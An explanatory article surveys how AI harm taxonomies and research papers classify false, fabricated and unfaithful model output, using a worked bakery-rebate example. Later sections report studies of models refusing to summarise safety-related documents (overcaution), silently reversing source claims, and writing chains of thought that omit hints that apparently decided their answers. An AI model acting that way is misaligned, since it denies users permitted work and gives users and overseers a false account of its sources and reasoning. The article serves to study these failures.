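# How AI harm taxonomies classify false, fabricated and unfaithful model output

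## What an AI harm taxonomy is and why false output is hard to place in one

An AI harm taxonomy is an organized set of categories for the damage that AI systems cause or could cause. Typical categories are bodily injury, loss of money, damage to reputation and loss of privacy. Many taxonomies have two levels, with a few broad types at the top and a longer list of specific harms under each. Each category has a short definition, so that two people reading the same news story are more likely to choose the same label.

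False, fabricated or unfaithful output is hard to place in these lists. Output is false if it contradicts facts about the world, fabricated if it presents something invented, such as a court case or a quotation, as real, and unfaithful if it departs from the source or instruction that the user gave the model. People commonly call all three hallucination. Some taxonomies list it as a harm, some as a risk, and some as a technical fault that may lead to many different harms.

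### Who makes taxonomies, and what for

More than 25 volunteers built one of the broader AI harm taxonomies after answering an open call from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes the result. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University merged two earlier lists, revised them against 499 reported incidents and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote a framework that separates tangible from intangible harms. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* includes a version of the framework adapted to the AI Incident Database, a public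 archive of AI failures.

Standards agencies and intergovernmental bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), publish their own schemes. Companies do too. Microsoft has harm guidelines for its product teams, and Google DeepMind has a taxonomy with six areas, one of which is "Misinformation Harms". *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) uses the DeepMind taxonomy to sort risks. Abercrombie and colleagues criticize existing taxonomies because they "tend to reflect the goals and biases of their creators". This criticism is fair, but a list made for a purpose probably can't avoid the problem.

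The most obvious use of a harm taxonomy is in reporting, since people who report AI failures need fields to fill in. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists how institutions can use these reports to improve systems so that the same harm does not recur, spot new risks, test whether safeguards work, and estimate risks for insurers. Categories are also needed to count incidents by type. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, and breaking down such a total requires a list of types. Li and colleagues wanted such a breakdown to set priorities, since which risk an organisation should tackle first depends partly on how often a harm occurs and whom it affects.

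Under the European Union's AI Act, the category of harm also determines how soon a company must report an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. Regulators in different countries also need common reference points to work together, and OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives this as the main reason for defining AI incidents.

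### From a missing fact to a lost sum

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) explains that the output approximates the statistical distribution of the training data, and that such prediction can produce both accurate and inaccurate statements. The prediction step does not check whether a statement is true.

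Such a statement can lead to damage, as in this invented example. Marta runs a small bakery and asks a chatbot for the deadline to apply for her town's €600 energy rebate. The true deadline is 31 May.

1. **Missing knowledge.** The model's training data did not include the deadline.
2. **False statement.** The model answers "30 June", in the same confident tone as its correct answers.
3. **Belief.** Marta takes the date to be right.
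4. **Action.** She puts the form aside and sends it in the middle of June.
5. **Loss.** The town rejects the application, and she is €600 poorer than she would have been.

The same model error might not lead to any harm. Marta might doubt the date, call the town hall, or apply early, in April, and in each case she would get her rebate.

### Harm, risk, failure mode and incident

Harm is damage to the interests of a person, group, organisation, society or the environment. Li and colleagues define it as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, while Abercrombie and colleagues speak of physical, psychological or other damage "to third-parties". Their list includes harms to users, such as addiction, so the definition appears to cover Marta, who was using the system herself, although a strict reading of "third-parties" would exclude her. In her case the harm is the lost €600.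 NIST notes that harm presumes a baseline that the harmful thing makes worse, so whether her loss counts depends on what would have happened without the chatbot. If Marta would otherwise have rung the town hall, the chatbot cost her €600. If she had never heard of the rebate until the chatbot mentioned it, she is no worse off than if she hadn't used the chatbot, and the case for calling the result a harm is weaker.

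Safety engineers define risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). They call a potential source of harm a hazard. NIST's definition of risk is similar but refers to an "event" and its consequences instead of harm. *AI Harmonics* (2025) starts at an earlier stage than harm and multiplies the probability of an error, malfunction or exploitation by the expected impact of that event.

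Suppose 1,000 business owners ask the chatbot Marta's question, 50 get a wrong date, and two of those 50 apply late and lose €600 each.

- Counting from the harm, the probability is 2/1,000 and the severity €600, which gives an expected loss of €1.20 per question.
- Counting from the error, the probability is 50/1,000 and the average impact of an error is €1,200/50, or €24. The product is again €1.20.

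The two methods give the same estimate of the risk, as long as the average harm includes the errors that hurt nobody. They give different counts of how often something goes wrong, with 50 cases under one method and two under the other. A warning that made every reader check the date would reduce the count of two to zero but leave the count of 50 unchanged.

A failure mode is a way in which a system, its makers or its users go wrong, whether or not harm follows. The term comes from engineering, where engineers conducting a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis list a component's functions or a process's steps, work out how each could go wrong, and identify the cause and impact of each possible failure. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) stay close to the engineering sense, describing a failure mode as the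 specific way a system departs from its intended function.

That wording covers a language model's false output only if the intended function is the one the makers offer to the public, which is answering questions. If the intended function were predicting likely words, one could argue that Marta's chatbot worked as intended, since NIST calls false output "a natural result of the way generative models are designed". Jiao and colleagues evidently have the public function in mind, because they include hallucination and fabrication among their failure modes. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a failure mode more widely, as any way in which a system, its creators, its users or the social structures around it bring risk or harm to someone. Under that definition, Marta's decision not to check the date could also be a failure mode.

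An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or, on some definitions, nearly did. Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on whether near misses count. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It classes events that could plausibly have led to such harm, including near misses, as "hazards". The AI Incident Database does count near misses as incidents, but its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that something outside the system prevented the harm, which excludes cases where a safeguard worked as designed.

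Small changes to Marta's story move it from one class to another.

| What happens | AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | OECD (Perset and Aranda) | "Serious incident" in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta ignores the wrong date | Usually an issue or product error | At most a hazard | No |
| A town clerk happens to ring and warns her in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) | No |
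| She applies late and loses €600 | Incident | Incident (financial loss counts as harm to property) | Only if the loss amounts to serious harm |

The database's editors apply the same logic to invented legal citations. If a lawyer catches one in a private draft, Atherton and McGregor would normally call it an issue or a product error. If the lawyer files it in court, it is an incident, and the editors date it to the day of the filing, not the day the model wrote the citation.

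Definitions of this kind affect which events researchers see. Li and colleagues left out the OECD's incident monitor, partly because it defined an incident more broadly than the two databases they used. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Jiao and colleagues, however, took 1,143 of their 1,331 cases from the monitor.

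### Where the label goes

A taxonomy can label any step in the chain from missing knowledge to the resulting loss, and the choice of step determines whether hallucination is a category.

Some schemes start with causes. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, one of several that the AI Incident Database hosts, records the technical reasons for a failure, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence* gives insufficient training data as an example. That label fits the gap in the chatbot's knowledge, but it would fit equally well if the chatbot had admitted the gap and Marta had missed the deadline because she had no answer.

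Taxonomies list hallucination as its own category when they classify the false statement itself. Li and colleagues put it in a column for failure modes, with harm in a separate column. NIST calls it "confabulation" and includes it in a list of twelve risks. NIST deliberately mixes kinds of label in this list, naming some risks for their outcome, some for the object affected and some for their source. Confabulation, a source of harm, is therefore listed alongside data privacy, which is something that can be harmed.

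Belief is harder to classify. Abercrombie and colleagues list over-reliance, meaning excessive faith in a system's accuracy, among psychological harms. Jiao and colleagues use the term both for a type of harm and in the name of a failure mode. Both uses make sense, because Marta's misplaced trust is a bad state for her to be in and also the reason she lost the money.

The severity of harm from a false output can depend more on how people act on it than on the error itself. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues consider the model's mistake ordinary and attribute the severity to the school's escalation procedure, which did not require anyone to confirm the alarm before an armed response. Their coding rules allow only one primary failure mode per incident, so they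 chose a general failure of reliability and recorded the missing confirmation as a contributing factor, which their counts leave out.

A taxonomy that labels the loss does not record that a hallucination caused it. Marta's €600 loss counts as "financial/earnings loss" in the AIAAIC scheme and as harm to property in the OECD's. Both labels would be the same if the chatbot had given the right date and an automated payment system had then lost her form. Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately classify harms separately from causes and risks because they want categories that the public can understand and that do not depend on any one technology. The label therefore doesn't help someone who wants to repair the chatbot.

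False information may count as a harm even before anyone loses money, if it degrades what a society can know or trust. Perset and Aranda place misinformation among breaches of fundamental rights, and the AIAAIC list has an entry for the degradation of information that explicitly mentions hallucinatory content. A taxonomy that lists only harms can therefore still include hallucination, provided that its makers consider the degradation of public information a harm.

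Sidhu and colleagues are relaxed about this variety. Conflicting definitions of an incident cause real friction, in their view, because legal duties depend on them, whereas taxonomies of causes and taxonomies of harms answer different questions and a database can run several at once. That is persuasive in principle. In practice, they add, nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's taxonomies to the whole database, so a search for hallucination there covers only the records that someone has labelled under a scheme with a place for it. What matters about any given scheme, then, is where on the chain its makers put false output, and for what reason. The main families are these:

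- lists of harms, such as the AIAAIC taxonomy and CSET's framework;
- lists of risks, such as NIST's and the MIT AI Risk Repository;
- lists of causes and failures, such as Goals, Methods and Failures;
- schemes that record harm and failure mode separately, such as those of Li and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues;
- official definitions of incidents and hazards, such as those of the OECD and the EU AI Act.

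## False to the world, false to the source, or invented

Marta's chatbot had no document to work from when it gave her the wrong deadline, so a checker could compare its answer only with the facts. Often there is also a source document to check against. Suppose Marta pastes in the town's leaflet, which gives the rebate as €600 and the deadline as 31 May, and asks for a summary. The chatbot replies that the town pays €600, that she must apply by 30 June, and that Councillor Aldo Ferri confirmed the date in a press release. The amount is right, but the date contradicts both the leaflet and the town's actual rule, and the councillor and his press release do not exist.

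Researchers use "factuality" to mean agreement with the facts and "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the supplied text or instruction. A fabricated claim, such as the one about the councillor, has no corresponding fact or source.

### Checking an output claim by claim

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let O be the set of claims in the output, S the source text and W the set of all true claims. For each claim c in O, a checker asks:

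- Is c in W? If not, c is a factual error.
- Does S entail c, so that anyone who accepts S must also accept c? If not, c is unfaithful, either because S contradicts it or because S is silent on the matter.
- Does c present as real a person, document or event that exists neither in the world nor in S? If so, c is a fabrication.

An output fails a check if any claim in it fails. The claim about Councillor Ferri fails all three checks, so fabrication overlaps with the other two failures, but it deserves its own name because nobody can correct a fabricated claim. An editor can change 30 June to 31 May, but can only delete the press release. None of the checks depends on how confident the model was, what it had stored, or whether anyone meant to deceive.

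Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses a similar scheme, with one set of assertions for the input and one for the output. Gumaan adds that how much new information an output may contain depends on the task. A translation should add nothing, whereas a chat partner who only repeated the user's facts would be dull.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, judge whole answers instead of claims. For each question they assume a set of acceptable answers and count anything outside it as a hallucination. This is simpler, but it groups together a wrong date, an ignored instruction and a logical error. They acknowledge that it also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if its wording is not in the set.

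### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in summarisation

The older pair of terms comes from research on automatic summaries, where there is always a source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic if the system misused material from the document, and extrinsic if it added material that a reader could not infer from it. For each of 500 BBC news articles, they took the journalist's one-sentence summary and generated another with each of four systems. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each of the 2,500 summaries.

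Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries contained a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations were far more common (63% to 72% of summaries) than intrinsic ones (17% to 20%). The journalists' own sentences did no better, with 76.9% containing a hallucination and 73.1% containing an extrinsic one, a higher extrinsic share than any system's. This is because the researchers used each BBC article's opening sentence as the summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. A claim that the rest of the article does not support is therefore not necessarily an error.

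In a further round, annotators with access to Wikipedia and Google judged whether the hallucinated machine-written summaries were true, and Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. The test was strict, since a summary counted as true only if all three annotators agreed. For the best system, which was pretrained on a large body of general text, 6.6% of extrinsic hallucinations were true, compared with 2.2% for a system without pretraining. Today's models are far more capable and contain much more factual information, so a larger share of what they add is probably true.

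In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) extended the two terms to translation, dialogue and other tasks, with slightly different definitions. An intrinsic hallucination now contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one can be neither supported nor refuted by it. If an article says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, the addition is extrinsic.

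The change in wording reclassifies some cases. One system in the 2020 study generated the phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" from an article in which Khan appears only as a candidate's likely rival. Maynez and colleagues classed this as intrinsic because the system had recombined the article's own terms. Nothing in the article shows whether Khan had ever been mayor, so the same phrase is extrinsic under the later wording.

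Ji and colleagues also count a privacy leak as hallucination. If a model reproduces a real person's email address from its training data, the leak does harm because the address is correct, but the output is still unfaithful because the address is not in the source.

### What happens when there is no source

Users ask chatbots most questions without providing a document. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a different split, between factuality and faithfulness hallucinations.

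Factuality hallucination has two subtypes. In a factual contradiction, the output conflicts with a known fact, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone. In a factual fabrication, no one can verify the claim. The taxonomy's example is an answer saying that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. The taxonomy also classes exaggeration as fabrication, such as the claim that the tower is widely recognised as the start of green architecture, although that claim refers to nothing invented.

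Faithfulness hallucination has three subtypes:

- instruction inconsistency, as when a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question instead;
- context inconsistency, as when a passage puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the summary puts it in the mountains;
- logical inconsistency, as when a model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

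*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still uses this split. The logical subtype fits the split poorly because it concerns whether an output agrees with itself, rather than with the world or anything the user supplied.

### A new meaning for "extrinsic"

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, that Huang and colleagues confuse hallucination with factuality. Several people worked on both *HalluLens* and the 2022 survey, and *HalluLens* keeps the survey's two terms but redefines one. An intrinsic hallucination is still inconsistent with the input, but an extrinsic hallucination is now one that is inconsistent with the model's training data.

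Bang and colleagues' main example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. A user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and the model names Tokyo. The answer is false because the Paris games had taken place, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. A description of the stock of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, is an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the training data could support it.

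They give two reasons for the change. Judging whether output is true requires an outside authority, which people may dispute, whereas judging whether it is hallucinated requires only the model's input and training data. Hallucination and factual error also have different remedies. Declining to answer when it lacks information makes a model hallucinate less but adds nothing to its knowledge, while access to up-to-date documents can correct its answer about the Olympics.

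Outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. For what no model can have seen, they use made-up names. In their short-answer test, a second model compares each answer with a reference answer from Wikipedia, so in practice the test measures factuality, restricted to facts that the model has presumably met. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) point out a different limitation of the test with made-up names in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* It measures whether a model answers when it should decline, and does not directly identify fabricated statements.

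The new distinction matters less to the person who relies on the answer. If the training data had included an old page from the town's website with a 30 June deadline, Marta's wrong date would not be a hallucination in this sense, but she would still lose €600.

Li, Wang and colleagues also take the training data into account, but they treat the facts in it as a subset of the true facts. Their notation therefore can't represent an answer that repeats a false or outdated training text, as in the Olympics case. They call an answer a "procedural hallucination" if every statement in it is true but no training item supports it. Read literally, their formula would also count a sound conclusion drawn from two training facts together as a hallucination, because it requires a single training item to support the statement.

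Other writers have combined the meanings. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic as inconsistent with "training data or reality", so the Olympics answer counts as a hallucination again. When Huang and colleagues describe the older terms, they call an output extrinsic only if neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify it.

One word from the 2020 study shows how much these definitions differ. An article about the race for London mayor didn't give the year of the election, but the journalist and one of the systems both included the correct year, "2016", in their summaries. The table is based on the assumption that the year was in the training data.

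| Definition | What makes a claim extrinsic | The added "2016" |
|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | A reader cannot infer it from the document | Extrinsic, and true |
| Ji and colleagues | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues, on the older terms | Neither the source nor outside knowledge can verify it | Neither kind |
| Bang and colleagues | It is inconsistent with the training data | Intrinsic, since the input does not support it |
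| Cossio | It is inconsistent with training data or reality | Neither kind |

The same correct year can therefore count as an extrinsic hallucination, an intrinsic one or none, depending on the definition. Later papers add to the confusion. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) credits the training-data sense to Ji and colleagues, who do not use it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) keeps the source-based definitions but illustrates intrinsic hallucination with a model that names Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is an error about the world. Readers have to check how a paper defines "extrinsic hallucination" before comparing its reported rate with others.

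### True but unfaithful: Google's founding year

Recording truth and support separately is safer. Hajji and colleagues use the example of a document that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and a model that answers 1998, which is the true year but not the one in the document. If the document also correctly describes Google as a search company, answers based on this one text can cover all four combinations of true or false and supported or unsupported.

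| | The document supports the claim | The document does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | Google is a search company | Google dates from 1998 |
| **The claim is false** | Google dates from 2001 | Google dates from 2003 |

Hajji and colleagues use the 1998 answer to argue against the split between factuality and faithfulness, which they say automatically counts any true output as faithful. This misdescribes the framework of Huang and colleagues, whose own example of instruction inconsistency is the true sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Huang and colleagues and Bang and colleagues can both classify the 1998 answer, but they disagree about the 2001 answer. Huang and colleagues classify it as a factual contradiction, while Bang and colleagues do not count it as an intrinsic hallucination, because the model followed its input.

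Which answer is better depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks how old Google is needs 1998, while someone checking the document for mistakes needs 2001, because a silent correction would hide the mistake. The best answer for both gives the document's year and adds that it is wrong.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models often make the silent correction. The study had 22 model versions from eight families summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair followed the same template, in the style of an institutional report, and differed only in the central claim. One version agreed with what models generally hold to be true, and the other conflicted with it. A summary passed if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer.

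Every model was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Within model families, the gap tended to grow with size. It was 7.2 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 26.1 for the larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap and was faithful to 66.7% of the conflicting documents. But Zahraei and colleagues count a refusal to summarise as unfaithful, and refusal was its main failure on safety-related documents (46.6%). It reversed the document's claim without notice in only 1.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for one version of Tulu 3. The model with the widest gap is therefore not the most misleading, because a refusal leaves the reader uninformed but doesn't create a false belief about the document, as a silent reversal does.

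Zahraei and colleagues do not count a summary that reverses its source as hallucination, a word they reserve for inventing content absent from the source. Such a summary is clearly an intrinsic hallucination under the definitions of Ji and colleagues and of Bang and colleagues.

The type of failure also affects which detection methods work. Hajji and colleagues found that sampling several answers and comparing their meaning worked well for extrinsic hallucinations, in the training-data sense, but generally failed on intrinsic ones. One likely reason is that a model that answers 1998 despite what its document says may do so every time, so its answers agree.

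### Eleven categories, some without a false claim

*HAD* (short for hallucination detection; Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides Huang and colleagues' two branches into eleven categories. The examples below are shortened from *HAD*.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| *Faithfulness* | |
| Task type inconsistency | Asked to add up a list of numbers, the model removes the duplicates |
| Task requirement inconsistency | Asked for one broad category, the model gives two narrow ones |
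| Contradiction with input content | "Imposter Syndrome" in the question becomes "Imposters Syndrome" |
| Baseless information | Asked to correct a sentence about a barking dog, the model adds a squirrel |
| Information omission | In the same task, the model drops the dog's foe |
| Contradiction within output | A White Grapefruit Mule becomes a Red Grapefruit Mule |
| Structural incoherence | A recipe lists the same quarter cup of milk twice |
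| *Factuality* | |
| Factual recall error | The model places the footballer Messi at Barcelona, his former club |
| Factual inference error | The model explains old cartoons by computer colouring |
| Fabricated entity | An underwater "Sapphire Lattice" turns tropical seas turquoise |
| Fictional attribution | The model credits Tsar Nicholas II with invented secret negotiations |

The last two rows separate inventing a person or thing from attributing an invented deed or quotation to a real one. This distinction helps anyone recording harm, because only a real person has a reputation that can be damaged. Bang and colleagues might not count the Messi answer as a hallucination if the training data predate his transfer.

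To train a detector, Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to insert one error of a chosen type into each of many correct outputs. They then tested the detector on 2,248 items, half of which contained no errors. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines missed errors and false alarms, was 84.8 for baseless information and 81.5 for fabricated entities, but only 35.9 for factual recall errors and 26.9 for factual inference errors. Adding a relevant passage from Wikipedia raised the score for inference errors to 52.2 and for fabricated entities to 98.0, but barely changed the score for recall errors. A detector can check for baseless information using only the input, but checking a fact requires knowledge that a small detector may lack. The detector may perform worse in real use, because an output can contain several natural errors and GPT-4o's inserted errors may have a recognisable style.

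The longer list also counts ignored instructions and missing details as hallucinations, which is debatable. The case for including them is that the output departs from something the user supplied. An omission can also do as much damage as an invented detail. A summary of a patient's notes that leaves out a penicillin allergy is dangerous even if everything else in it is correct.

But checking the output claim by claim shows that these are different failures. Omitted claims are missing from O, so checking the claims in O will not find them. A checker also needs R, the set of claims in the source that the task requires, and has to check whether all of R appears in the output. An ignored instruction may involve no faulty claim. The user who wanted Spanish and got "The capital of France is Paris" has a useless answer, but not a false belief. Xu and colleagues define hallucination as output that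 "appears credible" while being incorrect or unfaithful, and a recipe with a repeated line hardly fits that definition. The earlier papers to which they trace the categories use the terms "instruction following failure" and "undertranslation", neither of which suggests that anything was made up.

Omission, structural incoherence and the two instruction categories make up 434 of the 1,124 faulty items (39%) in Xu and colleagues' test set, so whether they count as hallucination affects the numbers. Xu and colleagues built the set to cover every category, so this share reflects their design and not how often models fail in these ways. But a "hallucination rate" that includes such items measures other faults as well as untruth. It seems better to treat omission as a failure of faithfulness, and to call it hallucination only if the output is presented as complete, such as a list headed "All known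 allergies". Ignored instructions need a separate label.

### Stated reasons that do not match the real ones

"Unfaithful" can also describe a model's stated reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers call this text unfaithful if it does not reflect the process inside the model that produced the answer, so it cannot be tested for faithfulness by checking it against an encyclopedia or the user's document. Researchers usually test it by changing something in the question, seeing whether the answer changes, and then checking whether the stated reasoning mentions that factor.

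Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without help, and then again with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong option. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third presented it as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the suggested option, Young treated the hint as the cause and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Five kinds of hint together produced 10,276 such switches. Young left the sixth, which only reordered the options, out of the main comparison.

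With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. In the other 30% or so, the stated reasoning left out something that had apparently decided the answer. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of active parameters, a measure of model size, explained little of the difference between models. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest for the supposed earlier answer (35.5%) and highest for the stolen answer key (79.4%).

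These rates depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method, which searched for key phrases and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with Claude as the judge and 97.3% with the second method. The phrase search accepted any chain of thought that mentioned the professor's opinion, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds can therefore pass the search and be rejected by Claude.

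In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. Another possible explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves little room for reasons. In either case, users who see only the reply would usually not learn about the hint.

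The problem also appears without artificially planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which frontier models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning to support each answer. The paper also distinguishes a chain of thought that asserts a wrong cause from one that only omits an important part of the decision. Young's measure doesn't make this distinction, and counts a model as unfaithful whether it invents a justification or just leaves out the professor. An invented justification is also a factual error, because it is a false claim about the model itself. Leaving out a cause is closer to omission in a summary, because every stated step may be true even though the reader doesn't learn what decided the answer.

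## Mistake, confabulation, indifference to truth, or lie

Checking an output against the facts or a source shows what is wrong with it, but not how the model came to produce it. Marta's chatbot gave 30 June as the deadline when the true date was 31 May. At least four different states of the chatbot could lie behind that answer:

- It lacks the knowledge. Its training data did not include the deadline.
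- It has the knowledge but answers wrongly. It gives 31 May if Marta words her question one way and 30 June if she words it another way.
- It produces text without regard to truth. Its training rewarded answers that users liked, so it supplies a date whether or not it has any information.
- It states what it represents as false. Something in its internal state marks 31 May as the right date, and it gives 30 June anyway.

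Marta reads the same words and loses the same €600 in all four cases. But a developer repairing the chatbot needs to know whether to add information or change how the chatbot uses the information it has. Anyone assigning blame will want to know whether the answer was a lie, and some harm taxonomies sort harms by intent.

An answer alone rarely shows the state of the model that produced it. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *AI hallucination*, had three coders sort 243 distorted ChatGPT answers by type of error. Most of their eight main types, such as mathematical errors and factual errors, describe something a coder can see in the text. But "overfitting" means that a model has fitted its training data too closely, which a coder can't establish from one bad answer.

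### Asking the same question in other words

One way to get more evidence is to ask the model the same question again. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong answers that express no uncertainty. They then repeat the question under other conditions, including paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions (such as "Output only the answer") and different decoding settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words.

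If the model answers the original prompt correctly, there is nothing to classify. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels, and the original prompt counts as one of the conditions:

- **Semantic illusion:** the model answers correctly under at least one condition.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never answers correctly, but under at least one condition it declines to answer or says that it is unsure.
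- **Confabulation:** the model gives a wrong answer under every condition and never expresses uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment in which people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in memory.

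A researcher could ask the chatbot Marta's question in ten other wordings, such as "By what date must I send in the rebate form?" The table shows some possible results.

| Answer to Marta | Answers to the ten paraphrases | Label | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 June" | Ten wrong dates | Confabulation | Yes |
| "30 June" | Nine wrong dates, one "31 May" | Semantic illusion | Yes |
| "30 June" | Nine wrong dates, one "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty | No |
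| "30 June" | Eight wrong dates, one "31 May", one "I don't know" | Semantic illusion | Yes |
| "I don't know" | Nine "I don't know", one "31 May" | Semantic illusion | Yes |

Two of these results are odd. A single "I don't know" among the answers to the paraphrases is enough to keep Marta's confidently wrong answer from counting as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues exclude expressed uncertainty because it warns the reader that the model may be wrong, but Marta saw no warning. In the last row, the chatbot honestly told Marta that it did not know, yet the formula, read literally, counts this as a hallucination because one paraphrase produced the right date.

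The first problem affects many cases. Kim and colleagues tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on short factual questions. With three instructions that asked only for an answer, 36% of the questions the models got wrong led to confabulations, 62% to semantic illusions and 2% to expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added a fourth instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The share of hallucinations therefore dropped from 98% to 68%, although the models and the original prompts stayed the same.

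Knowing that a model would have admitted ignorance if invited to is useful, but it seems a poor reason to say that its original answer was not a hallucination. It would be clearer to record separately whether the answer the user received expressed doubt and what further questioning revealed.

The confabulation label also depends on which rewordings the researcher tried, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. An extra paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so they treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on the knowledge that a model cannot reach. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered 17% of 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A model with an independent 15% chance of answering each paraphrase correctly would fail all of them about 20% of the time with ten paraphrases (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20) and less than 1% of the time with 30.

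Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, because the resulting labels agree well with those from the full set (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). That is probably good enough for comparing methods over thousands of questions, but a one-in-five risk of the wrong label is high for a single incident like Marta's.

### What hallucination research has been counting

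Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-model papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% used the word for output unfaithful to a source, and 4% used it for output that contradicts itself. In 15% of the papers, the researchers concluded that the model needed outside knowledge, and in most of those papers (11% of the total) they had not tested whether a different wording would remove the error.

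They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so, which is a large gap even for a small sample of volunteers. Nineteen chose whether the model lacks the knowledge or misapplies it as among the most important dimensions for classifying hallucinations.

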